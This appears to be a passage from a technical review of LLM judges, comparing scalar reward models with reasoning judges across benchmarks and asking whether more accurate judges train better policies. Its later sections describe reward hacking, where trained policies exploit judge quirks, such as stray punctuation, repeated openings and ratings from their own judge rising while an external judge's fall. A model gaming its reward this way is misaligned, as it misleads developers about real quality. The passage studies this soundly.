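Accuracy falls steeply as the number of steps increases when models give short answers, but only slightly when they reason first, as the theory would suggest. (The last GSM8K column has only 14 problems.) But reasoning also adds more than 40 points on single-step problems, where a lack of sequential depth should hardly matter. Perhaps the estimates miss some steps, or the models have had little training in answering mathematics questions directly.

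Memorised answers probably don't explain the difference. Reasoning still added 60 to 65 points when the GSM8K problems had new names and numbers. But written reasoning also gives the model much more computation, and Kurtulush acknowledges that his design can't separate the benefit of extra computation from the benefit of sequential steps. On MMLU and ARC, the models may have seen some questions in training, which would hide a benefit from reasoning.

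### What to expect in each category

The theory and these experiments suggest that the subject of a response matters less than what the judge has to work out:

| Question for the judge | What one pass has to do | Expected loss without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse, or scold the user? | Recognise features of the text | Small |
| Is this statute quoted correctly? | Recall a fact | Small, if the model knows the fact |
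| Is every line of this worked solution valid? | Check short steps in parallel | Small |
| Is this bare final answer right? | Solve the problem, unless the answer is easy to check | Large if the solution has many dependent steps |
| What does this program return? | Work out values that the code doesn't show | Large for long or unfamiliar programs |

Code should therefore be harder for a scalar model than mathematics with every step written out, because a program rarely contains its own intermediate values. On JudgeBench, the early version of Jev has a larger deficit in code than in mathematics, as expected, but GPT-5.6 without reasoning does not.

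In safety, most judgments depend on recognising what a message asks for or what a response provides, so a scalar reward model should lose little accuracy by judging in one forward pass. The exceptions would be requests whose harm becomes clear only after several steps of reasoning, such as a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that together describe a dangerous procedure.

Length alone shouldn't make a scalar reward model much less accurate, because one forward pass can in principle check many independent claims in a long response. The model should have more trouble when a conclusion at the end depends on a chain of definitions and results spread over the earlier pages.

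The theory describes the limits of what a student could compute with the best possible weights. It doesn't predict how a trained student will perform on unfamiliar prompts, because the student may have learned the wrong weights, such as ones that rely on length or formatting.

The clearest prediction concerns mathematics. If a developer removes the intermediate steps from both responses and keeps the final answers, a scalar model should lose more accuracy than a reasoning judge that solves the problem itself. If the scalar model already does badly when every step is short and visible, a lack of sequential depth is probably not the cause.

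## How to tell missing reasoning from other causes

A scalar reward model may do worse than a reasoning judge because it doesn't write out its reasoning, or for other reasons, such as the differences in size, labels, input and threshold described earlier. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one and keeping the others fixed. Several experiments come close to this, and their results suggest different causes in different categories.

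All the figures in this section are accuracies. One study used scalar models trained on a judge's verdicts, but its results don't measure how often the models agree with that judge.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Subramanian tested two models with reasoning on and off, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
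| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

Each model is compared with itself, so differences in model size or training data can't explain these gains. But how much a model gains depends on the model as well as the task. On LLMBar, which tests whether a response follows the instruction, reasoning adds 17.4 points for the small model and only 1.8 for GPT-5.6, so a strong judge can do nearly as well on this task without written steps. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 still gains 8.7 points, or about 30 of the 350 pairs.

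When reasoning, the small model could write at most 4,000 tokens. If it ran out, Subramanian cut the reasoning short and forced a verdict. This happened for 26% to 63% of its verdicts, so a larger budget might have raised its scores. The model also judged each pair in only one order, so position bias could have affected the results. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *J1* that Llama 3.1 8B was right on 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. A bias that large could produce most of an 18-point gain, but this is unlikely here because the gain is similar on LLMBar and reasoning usually makes judges less sensitive to order.

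Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested each pair in both orders and reported results by RewardBench category. They also tried several ways of helping the judge without letting it think. These are the results for Qwen3 4B, an older model of the same size:

| Method | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
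| Several sampled verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| A rubric in the prompt | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| A reference answer in the prompt | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Thinking adds 19 points in the reasoning category (mathematics and code) and 3.5 points in safety.

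Kurtulush's experiments left open whether reasoning helps only because it uses more computation. The table also helps answer this question. In the reasoning category, thinking took about 2.5 times as much compute as answering immediately and added 19 points. Combining sampled verdicts took 3 times as much and added 0.7 points, and the seven examples took 8.7 times as much and added 2.1. Extra computation alone evidently doesn't explain the gain from thinking. It seems to matter that each step can use the results of earlier ones.

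In safety, the best method was a rubric without thinking, which scored 7.6 points higher than thinking. The rubrics define a good refusal and cover harmless requests that a model should answer. The judge's errors apparently came more from the lack of a clear policy than from too little reasoning. However, Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of RewardBench, so the rubrics may fit its labels unusually well. Their claim that rubrics work best for safety at every model size is also too strong, because the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 44.0% with a rubric and 48.1% with thinking, both below chance.

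A scalar student has to learn the policy from its labels, so if its verdicts on refusals differ from its teacher's, a developer should first check whether the labels follow the policy consistently and cover enough kinds of request.

### Closing the gap without reasoning

Three judges have almost the same accuracy on JudgeBench: Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning (84.0%), GPT-5.6 without reasoning (84.4%) and the decision model d1-ultra (84.6%). A developer whose small one-pass judge scores about 66% could therefore gain about 18 points by adding reasoning, using a stronger model or choosing a better decision model. So if adding reasoning closes the gap, that doesn't prove that missing reasoning was the only cause.

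Subramanian concludes that a small decision model's errors on correctness come mainly from a lack of reasoning. He compared one such model, Kev-4B, with Qwen3.5-4B, a generative judge of the same size. When Kev-4B answered a checklist about each response and Qwen judged without reasoning, their results were statistically indistinguishable on four of five benchmarks, so the decision-model format doesn't seem to be the problem. With reasoning, Qwen scored 15.7 points higher than Kev-4B on JudgeBench.

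Reasoning can therefore close the gap at this size, but a model can close part of it without reasoning. The decision model pplx-flash, with 4.5 billion parameters and a base model from the same family, scored 72.3% with the checklist, while Kev-4B scored 68.3%. A different training recipe probably explains most of the 4-point difference.

The gap between the best one-pass judge and the best reasoning judge is more informative, because better models and training have already had a chance to close it:

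| Benchmark | Best decision model | Best reasoning judge | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 84.6% | 94.7% | 10.1 points |
| LLMBar | 88.5% | 91.4% | 2.9 points |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.0% | 88.5% | 1.5 points |

Picking the best of 14 decision models slightly overstates one-pass performance, although stronger decision models exist. The remaining 10 points on JudgeBench are the part most likely to come from the lack of reasoning, which can explain little of the other two gaps.

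### Supplying the answer

Another test of the explanation is to give the judge the solution while still limiting it to one pass. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer to each prompt, then asked each decision model whether a response's final answer matched the reference. For the earlier digit puzzle, a judge given the reference "5" only has to check that one response ends in 5 and the other in 4, without applying any of the rules.

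Eleven of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench when they had a reference, statistically indistinguishable from the two reasoning judges. The same eleven scored between 69.1% and 84.6% when they compared the two responses without a reference.

These models lacked the right answer to compare with. If they had been bad at comparing texts, a reference wouldn't have helped much, because using one requires a comparison. The spread between the models also shrank from 15.5 points to 3.1, which suggests that they had differed mainly in how well they could solve the problems.

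The remaining errors may come largely from wrong reference answers. Suppose GPT-5.6's reference answer is right on 86% of the problems (an invented figure) and a judge recognises every match. If the wrong references match neither response, the judge guesses on the other 14% and is right half the time. Its accuracy is then 86% + 14%/2 = 93%, even though it compares answers without error.

A reference supplies facts as well as the result of reasoning, so it would also help a judge that lacked knowledge rather than reasoning. On JudgeBench, missing knowledge probably explains only a small part of the gain. Kev-4B scored 88.0% with GPT-5.6's references, while Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.0% with only its own reasoning. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a model of this size can apparently work out most of the missing answers itself. On the legal benchmark described earlier, references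 helped but reasoning barely did, as one would expect if the judges lacked legal knowledge.

References help less when the final answer doesn't determine whether a response is good. On RewardBench 2, 11 of the 14 decision models did worse with a reference than with a checklist. Jev 1.14 fell from 83.0% with a checklist to 75.4% with a reference. That benchmark includes safety and precise instructions, where a response can agree with the reference and still be the wrong choice.

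The same limitation may explain why the references in Jayarao and colleagues' study, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave less than half of the 19-point gain that thinking gave in the reasoning category. About two-thirds of that category is code, and a correct program can look different from the reference. The smallest model in the study gained nothing from references in this category, so comparing a response with a trusted answer also takes some ability.

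### Solving first or covering more criteria

If the missing reasoning is the work of solving the problem, a rationale that contains a solution should help more than one that lists many criteria. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rationale on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in *Beyond Length Scaling*. One version learned to solve the task first and then judge the responses against its solution. The other learned to combine criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone, from several independent rationales.

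Zhang and colleagues sorted pairs from five benchmarks into those about correctness and those about preference:

| Training | Rationale | Correctness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example rationales only | Solves first | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Example rationales only | Covers many criteria | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | Solves first | 77.7% | 71.0% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | Covers many criteria | 71.5% | 71.0% |

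After reinforcement learning, having the judge solve the problem before giving a verdict raised accuracy by 6.2 points on correctness tasks and made no difference on preference tasks. This fits the result with reference answers. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that each kind of rationale hurts performance when used for the wrong task, but solving first lowered preference accuracy only before reinforcement learning.

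Both versions write their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a judge would lose by judging in one pass. It suggests that the loss would be larger on correctness.

### Adding a critique before the score

A scalar model can also keep its ordinary output layer and write text before it scores. The model in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) first writes a critique c of the response. A scalar head then produces r(x, y, c), a score that depends on the prompt x, the response y and the critique.

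The researchers compared the critique models with ordinary scalar models built on the same Llama 3 base models and trained on the same preference pairs. The teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, had chosen the better response in each pair, so the ordinary scalar models were distilled from a judge. The critique models also learned from critiques the teacher wrote.

Writing critiques raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 5.84, with gains in all four categories. In chat and safety, the smaller model with critiques beat the larger model without them, so size didn't make up for the lack of critiques in those categories.

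The large effect on safety is surprising, given how little thinking helped Qwen3 4B there. One possible reason is that the experiment changes both what the student learns from and how it scores. The ordinary student learns only that response B won, while the critique student may also read that response A shamed the user, which teaches it part of the policy. A developer could separate these effects by training a third model on the critiques and having it score responses without writing a critique. If that model kept most of the gain, the ordinary student's problem would be that its labels contained too little information.

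Accuracy also depends on who wrote the critiques used in the last training stage. Ankner and colleagues normally trained the scalar head on the student's own critiques. When they used the teacher's critiques instead, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 for the larger. For the smaller model, this loss exceeds the whole gain from writing critiques. An experiment may therefore find no benefit from critiques only because it trained the scalar head on critiques the student did not write.

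Sampling up to sixteen critiques and averaging the scores helped only in the reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points. Within that category, the smaller model gained consistently only when the responses were one or two sentences long. Because none of the critiques builds on another, these results aren't evidence against the importance of sequential steps.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested whether the content of a critique matters by giving a scalar model critiques written by other models. These are the results for a scalar model built on LLaMA 7B:

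| Source of the critiques | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 49.3% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.3% | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0% | 62.7% | 75.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added 20 points in reasoning and less than 3 in safety, which resembles the effect of thinking on Qwen3 4B. The weak critic's text made the scalar model worse in all three categories, so extra text before the score isn't enough alone to improve it. These were poor reward models, with only 20% accuracy in ordinary chat before receiving critiques, so the size of the gains may not carry over to better ones.

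The amount of detail in a critique may matter too. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that handle more than text, trained a reward model to write critiques before scoring. Training on annotators' short comments brought no significant improvement, so the project expanded them into fuller explanations.

### Seeing one response or two

A scalar model never sees the competing response, which could account for some of its errors. J1 offers a way to check this, because Whitehouse and colleagues trained reasoning judges in two forms on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. One form reads both responses and picks a winner, while the other reads one response at a time and scores it.

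The table gives their accuracy on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, where the right response can be checked. For the form that sees both responses, accuracy is the average over the two orders. For the other form, a tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Sees both responses | Sees one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| J1, Llama 8B | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| J1, Llama 70B | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| J1, Qwen 32B | 74.4% | 75.8% |

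Seeing both responses makes almost no difference to these judges. The same seems to be true of the best decision model, d1-ultra, which scored 84.6% on JudgeBench when it compared the two responses and 84.3% when it answered a checklist about each one separately. This comparison is less controlled, because Haiku 5.5 wrote some of the checklist questions for each prompt. Still, the fact that a scalar model sees only one response at a time probably doesn't explain a ten-point gap in correctness.

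### J1 and scalar models by subject

Whitehouse and colleagues also compared J1 with scalar models that other groups had trained. This changes several things at once, but the results vary between subjects in a useful way:

| Judge | MMLU-Pro, knowledge | MATH | GPQA, science | MBPP+, Python | IFEval, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 27B, scalar | 68.8% | 73.2% | 56.8% | 68.8% | 66.0% |
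| DeepSeek 27B, generative | 64.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 50.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 75.6% | 85.2% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| J1, Qwen 32B | 82.2% | 93.3% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 66.8% |

The two DeepSeek models are the closest match, with the same size and the same number of preference pairs (237,000). The scalar model is more accurate in every subject, including by 19 points in Python, so writing a critique before the verdict doesn't guarantee a better judge.

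J1 leads the DeepSeek scalar model by 20 points in mathematics but by less than 1 point on instructions, and it trails by 3.5 points in Python. Some of its lead in mathematics may come from familiarity, since 5,000 of its training prompts came from MATH. But Qwen3, J1's starting model, already led the scalar model by 12 points in mathematics. The Python result agrees with Subramanian's test of choosing among sixteen answers, where reasoning had no visible benefit on the same kind of task.

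### When a rationale lowers accuracy

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the single-pass explanation. They tested four judges that gave numerical scores, using the probability-weighted mean of each judge's possible scores. In 30 of 40 comparisons, the judges were more accurate when they didn't write a brief rationale before scoring.

The likely reason is that writing an explanation concentrates the judge's probability on one score. As an invented example, suppose a judge that wrote many explanations would give response A a 7 in 70% of them and a 5 in the rest, and response B a 7 in 55% and a 5 in the rest. The means are 6.4 and 6.1, so A should win. A judge that scores without first writing an explanation may have these probabilities available and can rank A first.

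A judge that writes only its most likely explanation gives both responses a 7, so they tie. If it instead samples one explanation for each response, A wins 31.5% of the time, B wins 16.5%, and they tie on the remaining 52%. With half credit for ties, its accuracy would be 57.5%, although its average score clearly favours A.

The measured probabilities fit this account. GPT-4o's scores for single RewardBench responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Chegini and colleagues' results at strict thresholds have a similar cause.

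The effect differs by model and category. This table gives accuracy with single-response scores and the weighted mean:

| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 97.1% | 75.2% | 90.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, without | 94.3% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with explanation | 89.0% | 58.6% | 73.0% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without | 95.8% | 58.8% | 80.8% | 81.9% |

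The length of the reasoning may explain why these results differ from the 19-point gain that Jayarao and colleagues found in the reasoning category. Wang and colleagues asked models from 2024 for a brief explanation, while Jayarao and colleagues used Qwen3, which was trained to think at length. A few sentences may be too short to solve the problem but long enough to narrow the spread of the scores.

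Even brief explanations helped small judges choose directly between two responses, as they had helped Llama in the earlier comparison. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, was right on 69.8% of the reasoning pairs with an explanation and 44.1% without. In that setting, the benefit of reasoning outweighed the loss of information about probability.

A developer can avoid much of the loss by sampling several rationales and averaging their scores. Whitehouse and colleagues found that this reduced ties and raised accuracy for J1's single-response judges. If the judge is used to train another model, the averages can also serve as soft labels.

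### Which cause fits each category

The single-pass explanation fits problems that a judge has to solve, and other causes fit most of the remaining categories better:

| Category | Most likely cause of the gap | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic puzzles | No written reasoning | Reasoning or a reference answer closes most of the gap |
| Short programs | Size and training | Strong one-pass judges match reasoning judges |
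| Following instructions | Size and training | GPT-5.6 gains only 1.8 points from reasoning on LLMBar |
| Judging refusals | Labels that don't convey the policy | A rubric helps more than thinking |
| Filtering harmful messages | The threshold | Reasoning lowers recall when few false alarms are allowed |
| Long prompts | Size and training on long texts | Reasoning adds only 1.4 points for GPT-5.6 |
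| Unfamiliar prompts | Training labels and data | New labels improve the same student on RewardBench |

The entry for code applies only to short functions, because none of these experiments switches reasoning on and off for long programs alone.

It is also hard to tell from a task's subject whether it needs written steps. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Qwen 3.6-27B did almost as well on a test of conceptual arguments in a single pass as with a chain of thought, though people might expect such a test to require careful reasoning. Fine-tuning closed about half of the model's gap to Claude Opus on held-out data, so it gained more from training than from writing out its reasoning.

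A developer can run the same tests on a category where the student often disagrees with its teacher, starting by using the student's base model as a judge with and without reasoning. If reasoning greatly increases the base model's agreement with the teacher, and a reference answer does the same without reasoning, the student probably can't solve the problems in one pass. If a rubric helps more than either, better labels are a more promising remedy. If none of these helps, the base model may be too weak.

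These tests should include all the held-out items in the category, not just the ones on which student and teacher disagree. By definition, the student never matches the teacher on the disputed items, so if the tests used only those, even a judge that guesses would look like an improvement.

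## Whether the more accurate judge trains the better model

Developers mostly use a judge's test accuracy to predict how well the judge will train a policy. Researchers test this prediction by training policies against different judges and comparing the policies' responses. In several such experiments, the more accurate judge did not train the better policy.

### How training changes the judge's errors

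A test set contains responses written before training. The policy changes with every update, so the judge soon has to score responses unlike any in the test. Its errors can also add up in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

Suppose two judges compare pairs of short stories (the figures are invented). Judge A gets 15% of pairs wrong, each for a different reason. Judge B makes mistakes only when exactly one of the two stories has a twist ending, because it always picks that story, although twists have nothing to do with quality. If one story in ten has a twist, 18% of pairs contain exactly one story with a twist, and B gets half of those pairs wrong. B is therefore 91% accurate, while A is 85% accurate.

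A's mistakes push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out, while B's all push it towards twist endings. When half the stories have a twist, half of all pairs contain exactly one story with a twist, and B is wrong on 25% of pairs. Once the policy gives nearly every story a twist, B's error rate drops almost to zero, because few pairs still contain one story with a twist and one without.

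Rare errors also matter more in training than in a test, because training favours the highest-scoring responses. If a judge gives an undeserved top score to 1% of responses, the best of 16 responses will be one of these about 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes such responses more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward in this way without improving. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly for this reason.

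### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether scalar models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict how useful the models are. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. Selecting responses this way doesn't change the policy, so the policy can't learn to exploit the reward model.

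Training gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 scalar reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows six of the 17 models. The last two columns cover different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward model's starting point | Source of labels | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after training |
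|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and GPT-4o | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork and GPT-4o | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | GPT-4o | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained for longer | GPT-4o | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | GPT-4o, deliberately corrupted | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, but the policy it trained barely improved. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and mix of training prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, yet the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Very poor reward models did train poor policies. The worst, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

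Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They don't establish why lineage matters, but they found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, so a mismatched reward model may push the policy towards another model's style. A developer distilling a judge can easily follow their advice by starting the student from the policy's base model. However, all 17 reward models were scalar, so the experiment doesn't compare them with reasoning judges. They also report the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any later decline caused by the policy exploiting the reward model.

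Lee and colleagues had earlier seen a similar mismatch between the accuracy of reward models and the results of training with them. They trained some scalar models on human labels and others on a judge's labels, measured both kinds against human preferences, and used them to train policies.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | People preferred each policy half the time |
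| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | People preferred the policy trained with the judge's labels 52% of the time |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% of responses were harmless with human labels, 88% with the judge's |

Some of the accuracy gap is unsurprising, because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. But the safety result shows that the less accurate reward model can train the safer policy.

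Lee and colleagues also compared two sets of labels from the same judge. The judge wrote one set from a short prompt without reasoning, and the other from detailed instructions after reasoning first. The student trained on the labels without reasoning matched human preferences on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for the student trained on the reasoned labels. But people preferred the policy trained with the reasoned-label student 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. The reasoned labels were also more accurate than the others (78.0% against 76.1%), so label accuracy correctly predicted the better policy. A teacher's reasoning may therefore improve the policy even if the scalar student does worse on a test. However, this comparison involves only two policies, and the judge's instructions differed too.

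### Reasoning judges that trained weaker policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared reasoning judges with verdict-only judges as rewards for creative writing. Neither type has a scalar head, so the results are only indirect evidence about scalar models.

Raychev and colleagues first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with readers' votes as labels. This model, which they call Gold, gives verdicts without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Gold then labelled about 21,800 other pairs, which they used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges' "accuracy" on held-out pairs is therefore their agreement with Gold.

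The verdict-only students learned by imitating Gold's verdicts, while the reasoning students were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The reasoning students agreed with Gold more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised a reasoning judge's agreement with Gold from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating the rationales of a larger Qwen3 model raised it only to 64.7%.

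The students then trained policies through online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). At each step, the current policy writes two stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the trainer discards the pair. Otherwise, the loss is

−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

Here y⁺ is the story the judge prefers, y⁻ is the other one, π is a story's probability under the policy, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen reference policy. Reducing the loss makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻. The constant β was 0.02 in the main runs.

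Raychev and colleagues show that if a judge picks the wrong story, the gradient changes by β∇Δ, which depends on the two stories. Two judges that make equally many mistakes can therefore push a policy in different directions. Judges also contradict themselves on different pairs, so they leave the policy with different pairs to learn from. The researchers didn't measure how much either effect contributed to their results.

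The policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts every ten steps, for about 460 steps. Gold compared stories from different policies and checkpoints, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows the Elo lead of the best checkpoint trained with a verdict-only judge over the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

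| Policy size | Judge size | Verdict-only lead, Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judge trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead of 126 points corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each setting has one training run per judge type, so it isn't known how much a repeat would change the result. The same 4-billion-parameter judges appear in four of the eight rows, so a quirk in one of them could affect half the results.

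Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more points after their peak, an average of 130 by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with verdict-only judges. A similar decline occurred in a separate comparison, with a policy and a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters each. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from Gold fell from 803 to 502. The policy was apparently learning to write responses that its own judge rated highly but Gold didn't. However, another policy's Gold rating in this comparison rose by 128 points in ten steps, so the final ratings are noisy.

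The difference in training methods could explain why the verdict-only judges did better, since supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may produce different kinds of error. But higher agreement also failed to predict the better policy when Raychev and colleagues compared versions of one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, saved at different stages of its training. The version that agreed with Gold on 79.2% of pairs trained a better policy than the later version that agreed on 82.3%.

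Judge size also had a large effect. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the verdict-only judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's peak from 1,488 to 1,719. With the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the policy peaked at 1,507 and 1,451, about as high as with the 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge.

### Doubts about Gold's ratings

Gold may favour policies trained with verdict-only judges because it is also a verdict-only judge. A student trained in the same way could share some of Gold's odd preferences, and a policy that exploited them would get high scores from both. Raychev and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

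A high rating from Gold doesn't seem to guarantee good writing. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only checkpoint shared the same opening line. Gold compares only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt, so its ratings can't reflect repetition across prompts.

Raychev and colleagues also had a much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best checkpoints in two settings. It preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 17 of 40 pairs with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges. The researchers acknowledge that the total, 42 of 80, is inconclusive about which policies are better. But Gold's ratings imply that the verdict-only policies would win about 68% and 82% of the pairs in these settings, or roughly 60 of 80. Even allowing for noise in the second evaluator, which judged each pair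 only once, Gold's ratings probably overstate the advantage of verdict-only judges.

A student's agreement with Gold on fixed pairs didn't reliably predict how highly Gold would rate the policy that the student trained, whether or not Gold is a good judge of fiction. Agreement on held-out pairs may therefore be a poor way to choose a distilled model. The result doesn't show that reasoning judges are worse rewards for mathematics or code, because creative writing has no checkable answers and a judge has less to gain there from solving a problem first.

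### Reasoning judges as rewards in other subjects

*Reward Reasoning Model* describes a training run on general questions from the web, without reference answers. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight responses to each question, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared each response with four of the others, and the Elo ratings from these comparisons served as rewards. The policy's scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two tests with checkable answers, rose steadily during training. A reasoning judge can therefore provide useful rewards in the subjects these tests cover, but the experiment had no scalar reward model for comparison.

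A second experiment in the same paper trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a fixed set of pairs, labelled by a different judge each time. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 18.3 to 51.9 with labels from GPT-4o, 53.8 with labels from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 55.4 with labels from the 32-billion-parameter one. On RewardBench, GPT-4o scores 86.7%, the 7-billion-parameter judge 82.2% and the 32-billion-parameter judge 91.2%. The 7-billion-parameter judge's labels were therefore at least as useful as GPT-4o's, even though it is less accurate on RewardBench. The differences between the three trained models are small enough that chance could explain them.

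Hong and colleagues compare the two types directly and report that their reasoning judge trains a better policy than a scalar model does. But they also changed the training algorithm. The scalar model gives each response its own reward, while the reasoning judge compares pairs of responses and its verdicts go directly into the policy update. In one version, a verdict counts for less if the judge wrote a long rationale, on the assumption that the judge reasons longer when the choice is close. These changes, rather than the judge's reasoning, could explain the better result.

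### Distilled and direct feedback

A developer could measure what is lost in distillation by training the same policy twice with the same algorithm, once with the teacher's own scores and once with those of its scalar student. Lee and colleagues ran nearly this experiment with older models on summarising Reddit posts, using PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge in both runs. The distilled run used a scalar student of the same size, and the direct run used the judge's own ratings of each new summary.

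People preferred the directly trained policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation lost some of the judge's information and that the student became "stale". A student usually learns from responses that the initial policy wrote, so as the policy changes, its output resembles the student's training data less and less. Developers can periodically train a new student on fresh responses, but this takes extra work.

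The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. A third possible cause is that PaLM 2 Extra-Small was a poor judge of pairs. When the answers were swapped, it chose the same position 56% of the time, and it matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs. Position bias can't affect a judge that rates one summary at a time, so the direct run may have had better feedback from the start. The result isn't evidence for written reasoning either, because the prompt for direct ratings asked only for a score.

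A better labeling model may make up for what distillation loses. When the much larger PaLM 2 Large supplied the labels, people preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the direct run.

A judge with no training on the task can't become stale in this way, but it may provide a worse reward. With a policy and judges of 4 billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues found that training the judges on Gold's labels raised the policy's peak rating from 476 to 961 for verdict-only judges and from 542 to 803 for reasoning judges. Because Gold also assigned the ratings, they probably favoured judges trained on its labels.

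### Detecting a stale student

Keeping the policy close to its starting point limits both how far its responses can drift and how much it can improve. In online DPO, a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. In runs with a verdict-only judge, Raychev and colleagues recorded a peak Gold rating of 357 with β at 0.1 and 1,122 with β at 0.002. These runs lasted about 260 steps, so they don't show whether the policy with the smaller β would have declined later.

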